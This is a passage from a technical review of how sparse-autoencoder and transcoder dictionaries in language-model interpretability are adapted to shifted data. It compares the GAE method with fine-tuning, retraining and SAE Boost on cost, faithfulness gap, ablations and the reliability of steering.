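GAE has the highest score in all but one row, although several of its leads over the trained methods are tiny. It often improves the reconstruction too. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, replacing activations with their reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.0473 before adaptation and 0.0014 after. The gains on Llama were much smaller. The main score rose by about half a per cent, and the change in loss fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

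The difference in cost is much clearer:

| Remedy | What changes | Data | Time, GPT-2 | Time, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Potentially every unit | 5 million tokens | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Retraining | Every unit | 100 million tokens | 39 minutes | 4 hours |
| SAE Boost | Adds units | 100 million tokens | 39 minutes | 4 hours |
| Model's own text | Every unit | 100 million tokens | 39 minutes | 4 hours |
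| GAE | Directions and offset only | About 2,000 activations | 0.5 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

On Llama, GAE took about 30 seconds and fine-tuning took almost five and a half hours. GAE's times exclude the search for its settings, which Lim and colleagues repeated for each dataset, partly by checking the main score on held-out prompts. The retrained dictionaries kept their original settings. SAE Boost had only a tenth of the data that Koriagin and colleagues used for it, which may be why it sometimes did worse than no adaptation.

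A high score is weak evidence that the units are good explanations. The score compares each reconstruction with a version of itself that lacks some units, so it doesn't show that the original model relies on those units. Plain PCA also scored 0.910 for GPT-2 on HaluEval, well above the unadapted transcoder's 0.737, although PCA's directions aren't sparse and needn't be interpretable.

### What the gap leaves out

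The two propositions are about projecting activations onto r directions, but an SAE doesn't reconstruct activations that way. The GPT-2 dictionary's 24,576 directions almost certainly span the whole 768-dimensional space. If r were 768, both projections would leave the activations unchanged, so the gap would be zero on any data.

In the two-unit example, the dictionary's main direction is 30 degrees off, which gives the gap of 0.707 and the excess loss of 2. But one of the units points along (1, 0), where the new activations are largest, and the two directions together span the plane, so the dictionary already contains the directions needed to reconstruct the new data. If reconstruction still fails, the encoder is probably the cause, and GAE doesn't change the encoder. The rotation would only make things worse by merging the two units.

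Measurements on real SAEs raise the same doubt. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31. The GPT-2 SAE's gap was already 9.76 on the kind of data it was trained on, and rose only to 10.95 on HaluEval. By this measure, the SAE was badly misaligned even on data where it worked normally. The argument fits transcoders better, since the gap for GPT-2's transcoder rose from 5.89 to 9.97.

An ablation with that transcoder on HaluEval separates the two steps:

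| Steps used | Faithfulness gap | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 |

The refit alone improved the score but left most of the gap open. Closing the gap completely made the score much worse, probably because the rotation squeezed 24,576 directions into 32 dimensions and merged them, as in the plane. The rotation still gives the refit a better starting point. Lim and colleagues used the rotation alone in four of the six SAE tests on GPT-2 and Pythia and got good results, but they kept 512 of 768 dimensions for GPT-2 and 1,024 of 2,048 for Pythia, so the rotation lost much less.

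GAE also raised scores on held-out text from the original collections, where there was no obvious shift, from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2's transcoder and from 0.746 to 0.820 for Pythia's. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between samples from the same collection. Part of the benefit may also come from refitting the dictionary to the test text, whether or not the data have shifted.

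### Steering with an adapted dictionary

Because GAE keeps the encoder, a unit fires on the same inputs as before, including any wrong ones. The unit's direction changes, and with it the effect of steering. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a unit's values doesn't guarantee that its meaning or its effect on the output stays the same.

They checked this for nine units of the GPT-2 transcoder, three each for nationalities, first names and professions, all chosen using familiar data. They measured each unit's contributions by multiplying its value by the match between its direction and the vectors the model uses to score words. On HaluEval prompts, 93% to 96% of these contributions kept their sign after adaptation, and on average the units favoured words of the right kind slightly more than before. This is encouraging, but nine units with clear concepts are weak evidence about the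 other 24,567.

Some refitted directions are likely to cause problems in steering, because a refitted direction includes whatever tends to accompany the unit in the new data. If a unit for danger fires in financial filings mostly on warnings to investors, the refit may add some legal language to its direction, and steering with it could introduce legal wording into a story about a storm.

The other problem concerns rare concepts. The refit formula implies that a unit which never fires in the 2,048 activations keeps its direction from the rotation, so it stays inside the r-dimensional subspace. For the GPT-2 transcoder on financial filings, r was 4, so any units that never fired could push activations only within the same four dimensions and would hardly be distinct concepts to steer with.

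These studies did not test steering with SAE Boost or with SAEs trained on a model's own text, and Lim and colleagues tested GAE by removing units, not by amplifying a named concept. The best evidence for steering with an adapted dictionary is therefore still the chat-data SAE's larger effect on refusals. A useful test of the methods that need less compute would steer with the same named unit on the new data before and after adaptation, and check for side effects on other concepts.

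*YaPO* (2026) adapts the edit instead of the dictionary, keeping both the model and the SAE frozen. It learns a vector to add to the SAE's unit values, sets any negative results to zero, decodes the resulting values and corrects for the SAE's reconstruction error. The learned vector can combine many units, so it doesn't depend on a single unit having the right direction for the new domain. But training it requires examples of the preferred behaviour, and a vector that steers well doesn't show that the names of its units are still accurate in that domain.
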